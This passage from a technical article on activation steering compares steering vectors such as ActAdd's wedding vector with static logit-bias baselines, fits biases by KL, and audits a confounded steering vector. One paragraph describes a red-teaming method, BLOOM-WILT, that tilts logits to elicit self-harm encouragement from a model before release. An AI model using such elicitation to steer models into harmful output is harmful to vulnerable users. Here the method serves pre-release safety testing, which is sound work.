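
reproduces it exactly. The hypothesis only becomes testable when the same list has to work in a second context.

The paper provides many contexts. Turner and colleagues ran 500 documents, about 500,000 tokens, through the steered and unsteered models. For each token that occurred more than 20 times, they averaged the change in log-probability. These are the largest rises and falls:

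| Rose most | Average change | Fell most | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| bride | +1.62 | Image | −0.37 |
| br | +1.14 | .) | −0.35 |
| wedding | +1.03 | BP | −0.35 |
| weddings | +1.01 | ● | −0.32 |
| OG | +0.87 | Apple | −0.30 |

A rise of 1.62 makes "bride" about five times as likely. The falls are smaller and have no common theme.

This list is close to an estimate of the static bias $b_t$ that best approximates the vector's effect. To judge how good the approximation is, we would need to know how much each token's change varies around its average, but the paper gives only the averages. These averages also cover only the places where a token occurred, so the figure for "wedding" leaves out all the contexts in which the word would have been absurd.

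"OG" is a strange entry, as is "08", which rose by 0.71. Turner and colleagues conjecture that the model represents these tokens in superposition with wedding words, meaning their directions in activation space overlap. An output push would have the same side effect, because tokens with similar unembedding rows rise together.

The single prompt and the 500 documents used the same vector, layer and coefficient, so we can compare them. On the prompt, a tenfold rise and a contribution of 0.781 imply that the probability of " wedding" rose from about 3.4% to 34%, an increase of 2.7 in log-odds. In the documents, the word had a typical probability of 1% before steering. The same shift in log-odds would have raised its log-probability there by about 2.6, but the average rise was only 1.03. Occurrences where the word was already nearly certain lower the average, because their probability can barely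 rise. But they would have to make up about 60% of all occurrences to explain the gap, which is hard to reconcile with a typical probability of 1%.

So the vector probably boosted " wedding" less in the documents than on the prompt, and a strictly fixed bias doesn't fit both, though this is a rough calculation from published summaries. The difference may simply be due to length. The prompt is seven words long, while the documents averaged about 1,000 tokens, so later positions may have attended less to the altered one at the front. In that case the vector would favour the same words everywhere, but its effect would weaken with distance.

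### Generated text

Turner and colleagues tested how the effect of a steering vector depended on the layer where they added it. For each layer, they had GPT-2-XL continue "I went up to my friend and said" 200 times, with 40 tokens per continuation, and counted how many continuations contained a wedding word. About 2% did without steering, compared with over 90% when they added the vector at layer 6, the best layer. Steering already worked at the first layer and became less effective after layer 6.

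A strong enough logit bias could also reach 90%, and the sampling settings make this easier. The experiments used top-p sampling, which chose only from the most likely tokens that together made up 30% of the probability. The top-ranked token was therefore always chosen if its probability was above 30%, while tokens outside the group were never chosen, so a moderate increase in a word's logit can take it from almost never appearing to almost always appearing. An output also needed only one wedding word in 40 tokens to count as a success.

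Layer 6, which produced the most wedding words, also lies in the range where the vector raised perplexity on the shipping essay. A logit bias has the same trade-off, since a larger bias produces more wedding words but does more damage to other text.

Topics other than weddings are harder to measure by counting words, so Turner and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as a judge. They made vectors from single words for a range of topics, generated 100 continuations of "Did you know that" with each vector, and asked GPT-3.5 whether the text was related to the topic. At a coefficient of 2, the share of related texts rose by 5 to 20 percentage points for every topic except art. This test can't distinguish a model that is thinking about a topic from one that is only more likely to name it.

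*Experiments in Evaluating Steering Vectors*, an independent follow-up, used GPT-3 to score wedding vectors that ChatGPT had proposed. The effect depended heavily on the prompt and was generally stronger where weddings suited the context, as it would be with a static bias. Adding the three best vectors together, each at a third of its strength, worked better than any one of them. But the combined vector could also produce clumsy text, as when the model followed a sentence about science as the antidote to superstition with "I'm not a wedding expert".

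Some of the original demonstrations look even more like a push toward particular words. The demonstrations are selected examples, mostly the best of three attempts, and the blog post's opening love-and-hate example was the best of 30. A vector from "I talk about weddings constantly" led the model to write about how "you're supposed to talk about weddings". A vector from "I NEVER talk about people getting hurt" was meant to stop the model from discussing injuries, but when given a story in which a rock hurtles toward a child, the steered model wrote that the rock "was never talked about". A vector from "Je m'appelle", meant to make the model speak French, produced English sentences about an "appelle" that is a mare. In each case the output repeats words from the steering prompt. Raising those words' logits would have this effect, but attention heads that copy words could have it too.

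The Eiffel Tower example is a better candidate for an effect beyond a static logit bias. The vector is the difference between "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in France", added at layer 24. Asked to complete "To see the eiffel tower, people flock to", the steered model named the Vatican, Florence and the French Quarter of New Orleans in three attempts. A bias toward words associated with Italy would account for the first two, even though neither is the word "Rome", and the third is a mistake under either explanation. Slight variations on the prompts worked much less well. The example also failed on Llama-1-13B, which still answered Paris. The anger vector and the vector about people getting hurt failed on that model too.

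Only one demonstration gave the model a task that a static bias could not do. The steering prompt described a rule that the special phrase "AAAAHHHH" follows whenever the speaker says "goose". A static bias can't follow this rule, because it would have to make the phrase more likely only after "goose". Success would have been strong evidence that ActAdd does more than a static bias. Instead, the model's text about geese in New York's parks degenerated into fragments such as "I'm gonna die". The blog post concludes that ActAdd can get a model to mention some of a vector's content but can't yet give it conditional instructions.

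### Toxicity, sentiment and factual recall

In the paper, Turner and colleagues also compared ActAdd with other ways of controlling a model's output. They used the "Love" minus "Hate" vector on two larger models, OPT-6.7B and LLaMA-3-8B. To test toxicity, they had the models continue 1,000 prompts from a standard collection and scored the continuations with Perspective, an automatic toxicity rater. To test sentiment, they had the models continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment and used a classifier to check whether the models had succeeded.

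| Method | Toxicity (lower is better) | Positive to negative | Negative to positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered | 0.134 | 18% | 45% |
| OPT, ActAdd | 0.112 | 43% | 56% |
| OPT, PREADD-S | 0.134 | 63% | 62% |
| OPT, PREADD-D | 0.122 | – | – |
| FUDGE | 0.128 | 53% | 55% |
| Air-Decoding | 0.185 | – | – |
| LLaMA-3, unsteered | 0.114 | 14% | 42% |
| LLaMA-3, ActAdd | 0.108 | 27% | 67% |

ActAdd on OPT beat every rival on toxicity. On sentiment it lost to PREADD-S, though PREADD-S wrote far less fluent text. FUDGE, PREADD and Air-Decoding all act on the model's output probabilities, so it may seem that the table already contains the comparison we want. But these methods calculate a new adjustment at every step:

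$$z'_t = z_t + b_t(x)$$

FUDGE uses a classifier to estimate how likely the finished text is to have the desired property if a given candidate token comes next. PREADD runs the model a second time with an extra instruction before the prompt and shifts the logits according to the difference between the two runs. Air-Decoding adjusts each candidate according to the probability that attribute-specific versions of the model assign it at that point. All three methods can raise a word's score in one context and lower it in another, which a static bias can't do.

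Even if ActAdd beats these more flexible methods, it might not beat a static bias, because a flexible method can be badly tuned. Some of the other methods also ran on smaller models. The figures taken from other papers came from different sampling settings, with no top-p limit and no penalty on repeated words, and these settings affect what a model writes regardless of steering. Natural controls would have been a fixed penalty on insults and swear words for the toxicity test and a fixed bonus for words like "wonderful" for the sentiment test.

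The last benchmark checks for side effects. The version of ConceptNet used here has 29,774 sentences with a missing final word, such as "A salad spinner is used to remove", where the answer is "water". The wedding vector hardly changed how often the right answer was among the model's $K$ most likely tokens, across a range of $K$. A bias on wedding words would pass this test almost automatically, because it doesn't change the order of the other tokens. "Water" would drop in rank only if a wedding word moved above it.

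### Random vectors and extra tokens

Turner and colleagues ran controls for explanations other than a static logit bias. The first was that GPT-2-XL might react to any large disturbance, a reasonable concern because the vectors are large. The "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at layer 20 is roughly as long as the residual stream it is added to, and it works well at a coefficient of 10. They estimate that at this coefficient, about 90% of the stream at the altered positions comes from the vector.

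One ActAdd experiment replaced the anger vector with random numbers, scaled to the same length at each position. At a coefficient of 1, the random vector made no visible difference to the text. At 10, the model started to use female pronouns for Shrek, but the text remained coherent. Across dozens of prompts, the anger vector changed the next-token probabilities less than the random vector did, as measured by KL divergence from the unsteered model.

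These results rule out noise as the explanation. The direction of the vector matters, and Turner and colleagues reasonably infer that the anger vector has more targeted effects. But a logit bias on a few angry words would also make the text angrier while leaving most of the distribution unchanged, so it too would produce a smaller KL divergence than random noise.

The second explanation was that ActAdd works like an extra word in the prompt. The experiment tested this by putting the token " weddings" in front of each sentence and running the unsteered model. On wedding sentences, this lowered perplexity to 0.890 times its normal value, almost as much as the vector did. On unrelated sentences, it raised perplexity to 1.132 times its normal value, whereas the vector left it at 0.994. ActAdd is therefore not equivalent to adding this word. This difference is not evidence against a logit bias,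 which would also leave perplexity on unrelated sentences nearly unchanged.

Turner and colleagues also tested which part of the anger vector produces its effect. They replaced its layer-20 activations with the plain embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm", added at the same layer with the same coefficient. With the original vector, the model continued "I think you're" with a string of obscenities. With the embeddings, it continued with "a little bit of a liar", and other samples were no angrier than unsteered text.

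This test is relevant to our question because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding. The embedding of "Anger" is therefore also the direction that raises the logit of "Anger" at the output. Adding that direction was not enough to make the model's output angry. But angry people rarely say "anger", so a better logit bias would raise the logits of insults instead. The embeddings also have much smaller norms than layer-20 activations, so the test may have failed because the vector was too small.

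To deal with the difference in size, they recorded the vector just before layer 2, where activations are already much larger, and added it at layer 20. The results varied between insults and "you're a very nice person". Multiplying the vector by about 2.9, to match the length of the layer-20 version, made it more effective but still weaker than the original. The layers in between must therefore add something useful to the vector. This could be a representation of anger that later layers use in reasoning, or a list of rude words to make more likely, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

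Turner and colleagues also tried adding only the first part of the wedding vector, setting the rest of its 1,600 numbers to zero. For most prompts, the number of wedding words rose fairly smoothly as they included more of the vector. They suggest that attention heads detect the wedding direction with a dot product, which grows on average with each number included. The unembedding also computes dot products, so a vector that acted only by directly shifting the output logits would produce the same gradual rise.

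None of these controls changed the logits directly, and this was not the main concern of readers who commented on the blog post. Their longest discussion was about how ActAdd compares with an earlier method that adds vectors to a model's weights. The post did warn against settling on an explanation too early, noting that there are many ways vectors could make text more about weddings.

### Moving the vector along the prompt

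Another experiment added the wedding vector at the front, middle or end of the prompt "I went up to my friend and said". Continuations averaged 0.70, 0.81 and 0.87 wedding words respectively. With 100 continuations per position, each average has a standard error of roughly 0.09, so the trend is weak. The difference in quality was clearer, since only the additions at the end often broke the grammar.

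The reason is visible in the predictions at a position that carries the vector. After "said", the unsteered model predicts a quotation mark, a colon or "I". With the vector on "said" at a coefficient of 4, the five most likely tokens were "party", "ceremony", "dress", "with" and "photographer". Four of these relate to weddings, but the top one produces the ungrammatical sentence "I went up to my friend and said party".

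One commenter pointed out that the words on the list are natural continuations of " wedding", as in a wedding party, a wedding ceremony or a wedding dress. The model was predicting what comes next as if the word at that position had been "wedding" instead of "said". If the vector had simply raised the logits of wedding words, as a sceptic would expect, " wedding" itself should have been near the top of the list, and it was not. The model was therefore responding to the vector's content in a way that takes more than multiplying the embedding of " wedding" by the unembedding. However, its predictions reflected almost nothing else in the sentence.

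## How to build a logit-bias baseline

Comparing steering with a logit bias is informative only if the bias is well chosen. A steering vector might outperform a list of five wedding words because it changes what the model computes, or because the list leaves out relevant words such as "honeymoon". The four main ways to choose the bias values range from guessing them to calculating the static bias that comes closest to the steered model.

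### From word lists to measured shifts

The easiest baseline to build is a word list. The experimenter lists words that go with the behaviour and adds the same number to the logit of each. " wedding" and "wedding" need separate entries because they are different tokens, and "bridal" can only be raised through its first piece, " br", which also raises every other word that starts with that piece. A larger problem is that people tend to choose words that name a topic, while steering may promote other words, as the anger vector did with obscenities.

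*LocUS* (2026) automates the choice of words. It compares texts that show a property with texts that don't, and scores each word by $p_S\log(p_S/p_D)$, where $p_S$ and $p_D$ are the word's smoothed frequencies in the first and second sets. It then swaps the sets and scores the words again, drops very common words, and keeps the 70 highest scorers from each side. *LocUS* uses these words to select part of the unembedding for its own steering method, but an experimenter could also use them for a logit bias, by raising the logits of the 70 words that mark the property and lowering those of the other 70. In about a third of the settings, the researchers also removed overly generic words by hand.

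Multiplying the steering vector by the unembedding gives a baseline that needs neither a word list nor any text. The bias is $b = \alpha Wv$, as in the last-layer case. But a vector from the middle of the network may not point toward the words it will eventually promote. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) compared the unembedding rows of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with vectors trained on grade-school mathematics problems. The vector at layer 17 pointed toward words about checking steps and validating results, which makes sense. The vector at layer 2 pointed toward programming terms, and a bias on programming terms is presumably not what helps with arithmetic. (The paper used cosine similarity, which ignores the length of each unembedding row. A bias needs the plain dot product, because that is the amount by which the logit changes.)

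The projection is even less reliable for ActAdd. ActAdd can affect new text only through attention, so using the projection formula means guessing what the attention heads will copy.

We can measure what reaches the output instead of guessing. Sinii and colleagues did part of this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They steered at one layer at a time and averaged the resulting change in the residual stream after the last layer. The average change was similar for almost every steering layer, but clearly different when they steered at the last layer. Later layers therefore turn quite different interventions into a similar average effect on the output, which the raw projection of a vector can miss.

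The third baseline applies the same idea to the logits. Its bias is the steered model's logits minus the unsteered model's logits on the same fixed text, averaged over positions after removing any constant shared by all tokens at each position. This average is the $b_t$ in the earlier decomposition $\Delta_t(x) = b_t + r_t(x)$.

Another weakness of a plain average is that it counts every context equally, including the many in which the word has almost no chance of appearing. Suppose steering raises the logit of " wedding" by 3 in one context, where the word has a probability of 5%, and by 0.5 in 99 other contexts, where it has a probability of 0.01%. The average rise is about 0.5. In the first context, steering raises the word's probability to 51%, but the averaged bias raises it only to 8%.

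### The best static bias

The fourth baseline is the static bias whose predictions are closest to those of the steered model, as measured by KL divergence. We can derive its main properties in a few lines. Let $p_x$ be the unsteered model's distribution over the next token after text $x$, and $q_x$ the steered model's. A bias $b$ turns $p_x$ into

$$p^b_x(t) = \frac{p_x(t)\,e^{b_t}}{\sum_u p_x(u)\,e^{b_u}}$$

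and we want the $b$ that minimises the average KL divergence from the steered model to the biased one, with both scored on the same texts. Writing out the definition of KL gives

$$L(b) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(q_x\,\|\,p^b_x) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(q_x\,\|\,p_x) \;-\; \sum_t b_t\,\mathbb{E}_x[q_x(t)] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_x\log\sum_u p_x(u)\,e^{b_u}$$

The first term does not contain $b$, and the second is linear in it. The last is an average of log-sum-exp functions, which are convex. The whole problem is therefore convex, so it has no false minima, and any sensible downhill search will find the best bias. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, use the same log-sum-exp function to measure how far steering moves a model's predictions. Its second derivatives form the covariance matrix of the softmax, which never gives a negative variance.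 The variance is zero only for a change that adds the same number to every logit, so the best bias is unique up to such a constant. (The order of the two distributions matters. If we put the biased model first in the KL divergence, the problem is no longer convex.)

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each $b_t$ is zero:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_t} = \mathbb{E}_x[p^b_x(t)] - \mathbb{E}_x[q_x(t)] = 0$$

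The best static bias gives every token the same average probability over the fitting texts as the steered model. If steering makes " wedding" 2% likely on average, the biased model also makes it 2% likely on average. Fitting adjusts each token's bias $b_t$, raising it if the biased model's average probability for that token is too low and lowering it if the average is too high. Once the averages match, the two models can differ only in how they distribute each token's probability across contexts.

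In the example with 100 contexts, the fitted bias on " wedding" is 2.55. This raises the word's probability to 40% in the plausible context, much closer to the steered model's 51%, but makes it slightly too likely in the other 99. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) derive the general rule for a related problem, in which one constant vector has to approximate a retrained model. For small changes, the best constant vector is a weighted average of the ideal corrections for each context, with more weight on contexts whose predictions are more sensitive to the change. For a single token with probability $p$, the weight is $p(1-p)$, which is close to zero where the token is implausible.

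A logit bias for GPT-2-XL has about 50,000 parameters, one per token in the vocabulary, so it can easily fit chance patterns. If " Bergen" has a noticeable probability in only one of the fitting texts, and steering happens to halve it there, the fit will give " Bergen" a bias of about −0.7 and apply it to every other text about Norway. The experimenter should therefore fit the bias on one set of documents and measure it on another. Holding out other positions in the same documents is not enough, because a document repeats its own vocabulary. Penalizing large biases also helps and keeps the problem convex, but the average frequencies then match only approximately.

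A fair comparison also uses the kind of text the steering is meant for, since a bias fitted to encyclopedia articles may be a poor match for steering in a chat.

When a steering vector is added at the predicting position, final normalisation shrinks the original logits $z$, which a static bias $b$ can't reproduce. Fitting $s\,z + b$ instead of $z + b$, with a single number $s$ for all contexts, makes the comparison fairer because it accounts for the average shrinkage, and the problem stays convex. Since this baseline also changes the temperature, we should report its result alongside that of the plain bias.

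### Biases for some positions or contexts only

Many behaviours depend on how an answer opens. A model that begins with an apology will usually go on to refuse, and one that begins with "Sure" will usually comply. This suggests applying the bias only to the first generated token and letting the unmodified model generate the rest. The fit is the same as before but uses only the first position of each answer. If this reproduces the steered behaviour, the behaviour did not require the vector's effect on later tokens. The last-layer vector of Sinii and colleagues, which mostly raised "To" at the start of a solution, is an obvious candidate for this test.

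The other variant makes the bias depend on context. An experimenter could sort texts into classes, such as texts about events and all others, and fit a separate list of biases to each. Another option is to use one list $b$ with a strength $a(x)$ that depends on the text, so that the logits change by $a(x)\,b_t$. Such a bias is no longer static, and steering itself might amount to a context-dependent push of this kind. The rule for $a(x)$ has to use only the preceding text. Choosing the strength from the steered model's predictions in each context gives a useful upper limit on what such a bias could do, but it isn't a working method.

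Cai and colleagues provide some evidence that the switch matters. They froze a model and trained constant vectors to reproduce the gains that another copy had made through reinforcement learning, on tasks such as mathematics and code. With one vector in each of the chosen layers, they recovered more than 85% of the gain on most tasks. When they used a single layer, vectors in the lower and middle layers worked well, but vectors near the output did worse. They then let the strength of the late vectors vary from token to token:

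$$h' = h + B\,\sigma(A h)$$

In the simplest version, $B$ is one fixed direction and its strength, $\sigma(Ah)$, is a number between 0 and 1 computed from the current residual stream $h$. This version brought the predictions closer to those of the reinforcement-trained model and improved performance at all four late layers tested. A version with the same number of parameters but a constant strength did not help. The learned strengths at late layers clustered near 0 and 1, so the direction was mostly either applied at nearly full strength or hardly applied.

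A constant vector near the output is close to a static bias, because few layers remain that could make its effect depend on the context. The results therefore suggest that constant vectors in the middle layers succeed partly because later layers make their effect vary with context, unlike that of a static bias. This evidence is inconclusive, because a vector has far fewer free parameters than a full logit bias, and Cai and colleagues trained their vectors for reasoning tasks instead of deriving them from contrasting prompts.

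### The share of the effect that a bias explains

The KL divergences from the fit also give a natural measure of how much of steering's effect a bias reproduces:

$$\text{explained share} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(q_x\,\|\,p^b_x)}{\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(q_x\,\|\,p_x)}$$

The denominator is the distance between the steered and unsteered models, and the numerator is the distance remaining after we add the bias. The share is 1 if the bias reproduces steering exactly and 0 if the bias is zero. This formula follows from the derivation above and is not standard in the field.

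The word "share" is justified for the best static bias. Because its average frequencies match those of the steered model, the distances add up on the fitting texts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(q_x\,\|\,p_x) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(q_x\,\|\,p^b_x) + \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p^b_x\,\|\,p_x)$$

The total change from steering splits into a part that the bias reproduces and a part that it misses. This is only approximately true on held-out texts, where the bias's share of the change can be negative, meaning that the bias leaves the model further from the steered model than it would be with no bias. A bias built from a poorly chosen word list can have a negative share on any text.

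This invented example has two equally common contexts, and we only distinguish " wedding" from all other tokens. The best static bias on " wedding" is 1.66.

| | Unsteered | Steered | Biased | KL, steered to unsteered | KL, steered to biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm going to a" | 10% | 40% | 36.9% | 0.3112 | 0.0020 |
| Essay on shipping | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | 0.0039 | 0.0125 |
| Average | 5.5% | 21% | 21% | 0.1576 | 0.0072 |

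The explained share is $1 - 0.0072/0.1576$, or about 95%. But in the shipping essay, the biased model is three times as far from the steered model as the unsteered model is. The overall share doesn't show this because nearly all of the KL comes from the first context. Experimenters should therefore also report the share for each kind of text, especially text the steering wasn't supposed to affect.

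The closest published measure is the recovery ratio of Cai and colleagues, defined for a constant vector that imitates a retrained model. They prove that, for small changes and equally sensitive contexts, the ratio is $S/(1+S)$, where $S$ is the squared size of the average correction divided by the mean squared size of the variation around it. Applied to $\Delta_t(x) = b_t + r_t(x)$, this means a static bias explains 80% of the effect only if the squared size of $b_t$ is four times the mean squared size of $r_t$, with both measured by their influence on the predictions.

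Their analysis also shows that the share can be low simply because the strength of the push varies between contexts. In the earlier example, an attention head passes the vector on with a weight of 0.4 or 0.05. If each weight applies in half of the contexts, the average weight is 0.225, and the best constant push explains $0.225^2$ divided by the average of $0.4^2$ and $0.05^2$, which is 62%. The remaining 38% comes only from variation in strength, so a bias with one list and a varying strength would explain all of it. The experimenter should fit such a bias before concluding that steering changed the computation.

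The explained share also doesn't measure how much of the behaviour the bias reproduces. Cai and colleagues similarly warn that their ratio does not translate into a percentage of the gain in task scores. A bias with an explained share of 95% could fail the task completely if the missing 5% includes the one token that decides whether an answer is correct.

### Why equal length is not equal dose

Fitting a bias also sets its strength, but a word list or a projected vector needs a multiplier, and so does any steering vector we want to compare with another. Vectors of the same length can change the predictions by very different amounts, so matching their lengths, as researchers often do, is a poor way to equalise them.

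Entesari and colleagues show what length leaves out. If a small addition $u$ just before the unembedding changes the logits by $Wu$, the resulting KL divergence is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,u^\top F u = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_{t\sim p}\big[(Wu)_t\big]$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the predictions are to a change in each direction. The right-hand side is half the variance of the logit push across tokens, weighted by token probability. A push of 1 on a token with 20% probability gives a KL of about 0.08, while the same push on a token with 0.1% probability gives about 0.0005. An equal push on all tokens has no variance and therefore no effect, however long the vector that produces it. For a vector added earlier in the network, $F$ must also account for how the later layers respond. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) uses the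 derivatives of those layers to analyse how large the KL can become at a given strength.

Entesari and colleagues tested several ways of choosing vectors for a 1.2-billion-parameter model. One method produced vectors with a total length of 475 and a KL of 162, summed over the whole answer. Another produced vectors with a total length of 2,632 and a KL of 304. The second set was 5.5 times as long but, measured by KL, changed the predictions less than twice as much.

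Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, therefore match by KL when they compare a steering vector with random replacements. They set aside neutral prompts that have nothing to do with the behaviour and measure how far steering moves the model's predictions on them. For each vector, they search for the coefficient that brings this KL to between 0.09 and 0.11. The search never uses the behaviour scores, so nobody can tune the strength to make one vector look better. Let $\kappa$ be the KL budget, $g$ the gradient of the behaviour score (the direction in which it rises fastest) and $\sigma_v^2 = v^\top F v$ the sensitivity of the predictions to a vector $v$. For small interventions,

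$$\text{change in score} \approx \frac{g\cdot v}{\sigma_v}\,\sqrt{2\kappa}$$

At a fixed $\kappa$, only the direction of $v$ matters, which is what we want to compare. Luo and colleagues note that the match holds only for the chosen prompts, text length and model.

A KL budget works less well for comparing steering with a short word list, since the list can use up the whole budget on one word. Suppose " wedding" has a probability of 0.01% at each position in a neutral text. To reach a KL of 0.1 per position with a bias on this word alone, we would have to add about 7 to its logit, and then nearly one token in ten would be " wedding". Steering with the same KL might spread many small changes over the whole vocabulary and still read well. A comparison at one budget would therefore make the bias look absurd only because it was too strong. A better comparison uses a range of strengths for both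 methods and plots the behaviour against the KL on neutral text. The fitted bias avoids the problem because it has to match the steered model's frequency for every token.

### Why the comparison needs fixed text

All of these measurements use teacher forcing, because in free generation the words a model has already produced also affect its later predictions. If a bias raises the chance of a wedding word from 0.2% to 2% per token, the chance that a 40-token text contains at least one rises from 8% to 55%, and the first one makes others more likely. Counting wedding words in the finished text therefore combines the direct effect of the bias with the effect of earlier wedding words. The same is true for steering.

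Entesari and colleagues show mathematically that changing the vector at one position changes the KL for the whole text in two ways. It changes the prediction at that position, and it also changes which texts the model goes on to write, where later predictions may differ by more or less. Their method leaves out the second effect, which is hard to estimate because it varies so much between samples. The omission hardly matters for small vectors, but they give no such guarantee for large ones.

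Teacher forcing on texts from the unsteered model may never reach the situations that steering creates, such as the middle of a wedding speech. An experimenter can score both models on texts from the unsteered, steered and biased models and check whether the explained share is similar on all three. Another useful test is to let the steered model write the first 10 or 20 tokens and the unsteered model write the rest. If the text continues as it would have under steering, the opening words were enough to produce the later behaviour.

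### How far output-only methods get

*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* describes SWAI, a method that changes only the model's logits. SWAI uses labelled texts to build a table of token scores. Each score reflects how much more common the token is in, say, polite requests than in other requests, with a correction for rare tokens. At every step, SWAI takes the model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the half with the highest scores.

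The researchers tested it on base versions of Llama 3, which have no training in following instructions. The tasks were to rewrite news articles for one of three reading levels, to make requests polite, neutral or impolite, and to control toxicity. GPT-4o judged the results. GeDi and DExperts, the main rivals, also change the logits, but they use separately trained models to compute a new adjustment at each step. These are the accuracies, for the 8-billion-parameter model where the paper gives two sizes:

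| Task | Prompting | GeDi | DExperts | SWAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading level | 37.1% | 39.0% | 35.1% | 84.5% |
| Politeness | 56.7% | 22.1% | 68.8% | 77.2% |
| Toxicity | 50.3% | 52.6% | 76.9% | 78.3% |

The prompting figures are a weak comparison, since base models are bad at following prompts. The toxicity result is also weaker than it looks, because SWAI's recall was only 38.5% and DExperts had the better F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The reading-level result is more convincing. Three human annotators recognised the intended level in 63% to 78% of cases, depending on the level. The effect also depends on which tokens get which scores, and not just on disturbing the logits, since accuracy on reading level fell by 28 to 46 points when the researchers shuffled the scores among the tokens, and from 91.7% to 9.5% when they used the table for advanced texts to write elementary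 ones.

In the table, the full stop is among the highest-scoring tokens for elementary texts, along with " people" and " very", while the comma and " which" score highly for advanced ones. Raising the full stop's logit presumably shortens sentences. A bias can therefore change a text's style through punctuation and function words, which a hand-picked list of topical words would leave out.

SWAI is closer to a bias that the context switches on and off than to a static one. Its table of token scores never changes, but whether a token gets the bonus depends on which other tokens are in the top 100. A token with a middling score may be in the upper half in one context and the lower half in another, and a token outside the top 100 gets no bonus.

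Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, compare a truly static bias with one that adapts. They wanted to find rare harmful behaviours before a model's release, and their main test was whether Qwen3.5-4B would encourage self-harm in 100 simulated conversations. Their static method, TokenBias, asks the model to list words related to the behaviour and records its log-probabilities for the first word of the list. It multiplies these by a constant and adds them to the logits at every later step, whatever the conversation is about. The adaptive method, LogitTilt, runs the model a second time with an instruction to show the behaviour, and adds the log-probabilities from that run, times a strength $\beta$, to the normal ones:

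$$z_t = \log p(t\mid x) + \beta\,\log p(t\mid \text{instruction}, x)$$

The second term is new at every step, so LogitTilt is not static at all.

A language model rated how strongly each conversation showed the behaviour. The average rating was 51.0% when the researchers selected among several unmodified conversations per scenario. With a similar amount of computation and selection, TokenBias reached 64.7% and LogitTilt 99.5%. LogitTilt's text was also more natural, as measured by the probability the unmodified model assigned to a typical token, which was 37% for LogitTilt and 25% for TokenBias. A third method, which adds the difference between two smaller models' logits, reached only 22.0%. Its inventors had observed that this difference fades as an answer goes on, so it mostly affects the opening, which was apparently not enough in a conversation with several turns.

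The gap between 64.7% and 99.5% shows that adjusting the output according to context can help, but it probably overstates how much. TokenBias is only one static bias, derived from a list of words. A static bias fitted to LogitTilt's own predictions might have narrowed the gap, but nobody fitted one.

Entesari and colleagues use a bias that lies between these two. They add a separate vector just before the unembedding at each token position, which amounts to a different logit bias for each position. They optimise these vectors for each prompt, but the vectors don't respond to the words the model has written so far. On programming problems, the 1.2-billion-parameter model passed 73.9% of the tests this way, compared with 70.3% when they picked the best of 256 ordinary answers. With Llama-3-8B, the two methods tied at 73.3%.

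None of these three papers compares its output-only method with a vector added in the middle layers. SWAI's results still raise the standard of evidence for steering, because they show that a method can do well with a judge on style or politeness by changing only the output scores.

There also appears to be no published test of ActAdd against a static bias fitted to the steered model. The closest is the audit by Yuan and Vlachos, which matched a different steering vector with a bias on an answer label. Testing ActAdd this way would take little compute. Turner and colleagues already ran GPT-2-XL with and without the wedding vector on 500 documents, and the fit needs only the predictions from such a run. One could fit the bias on half of the documents and measure the explained share on the other half, separately near the start of each document and further on, where the vector's influence may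 have weakened.

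## An audit that matched steering with a logit bias

In August 2026, Yuan and Vlachos published an audit of a steering vector that seemed to repair a model's logic. The model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers. It had to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis or contradicts it, first writing out its reasoning and then giving one of the two labels. The questions follow four templates, filled with relations and names from Wikidata:

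| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Unsteered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is a friend of Bob. | Bob is a friend of Alice. | entailment | 99.7% |
| Alice is taller than Bob. Bob is taller than Charlie. | Alice is taller than Charlie. | entailment | 100% |
| Alice is married to Bob. | Alice is married to Alice. | contradiction | 0% |
| Alice is next to Bob. Bob is next to Charlie. | Alice is next to Charlie. | contradiction | 0% |

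The model answered "entailment" to almost everything. In a set of 16,384 questions it missed all 4,957 contradictions, but its overall accuracy was still 70%, because "entailment" was the right answer to 70% of the questions. In a larger run, 12 of 18 models detected fewer than 1% of the contradictions, though several of the 12 rarely produced a readable label of either kind. (The last template is debatable, since three people standing in a triangle are all next to one another. That affects whether the model failed at logic, but not whether the vector acts as a bias.)

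Yuan and Vlachos added a vector at layer 13, scaled to a length of 1.5, at every token the model generated, but only for the two contradiction templates. They call this oracle gating. Accuracy on the contradiction questions rose to 100%, with no new errors on the entailment questions. However, a model that writes "contradiction" whenever the vector is on would also get a perfect score. Yuan and Vlachos use gating deliberately, as the most favourable condition, and point out that nobody could deploy it without already knowing the type of each question.

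### Why the vector contained the label

The vector is the model's average activation on questions it answered correctly minus its average on questions it answered wrongly. An appendix describes the two groups as 100 contradiction questions that the model got right after seeing worked examples in the prompt, and 100 that it got wrong without them. All 200 are contradiction questions, so their content largely cancels. The answers don't cancel, because every correct one ends in "contradiction" and every wrong one in "entailment". The vector therefore contains the difference between writing one word and writing the other, whatever else it contains. Yuan and Vlachos call this the label-outcome confound. (The vector also contains the difference between a prompt with examples and a prompt without.)

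The main text instead describes the correct group as almost entirely entailment questions and the wrong group as contradiction questions. If so, the unsteered model would have written "entailment" in both groups, and the vector would contain no difference in the output label. Only the appendix's description explains why the vector pushes toward "contradiction".

The same confound can affect any two-way task in which a model's errors all go in the same direction. One remedy is to balance the groups so that both labels occur equally often in each. That is hard here because the group of wrong answers would need more cases where the model mistook entailment for contradiction, and the unsteered model made at most about 30 such errors on 11,427 entailment questions. Yuan and Vlachos also suggest removing the vector's component along the labels' unembedding rows, or swapping the labels in the templates.

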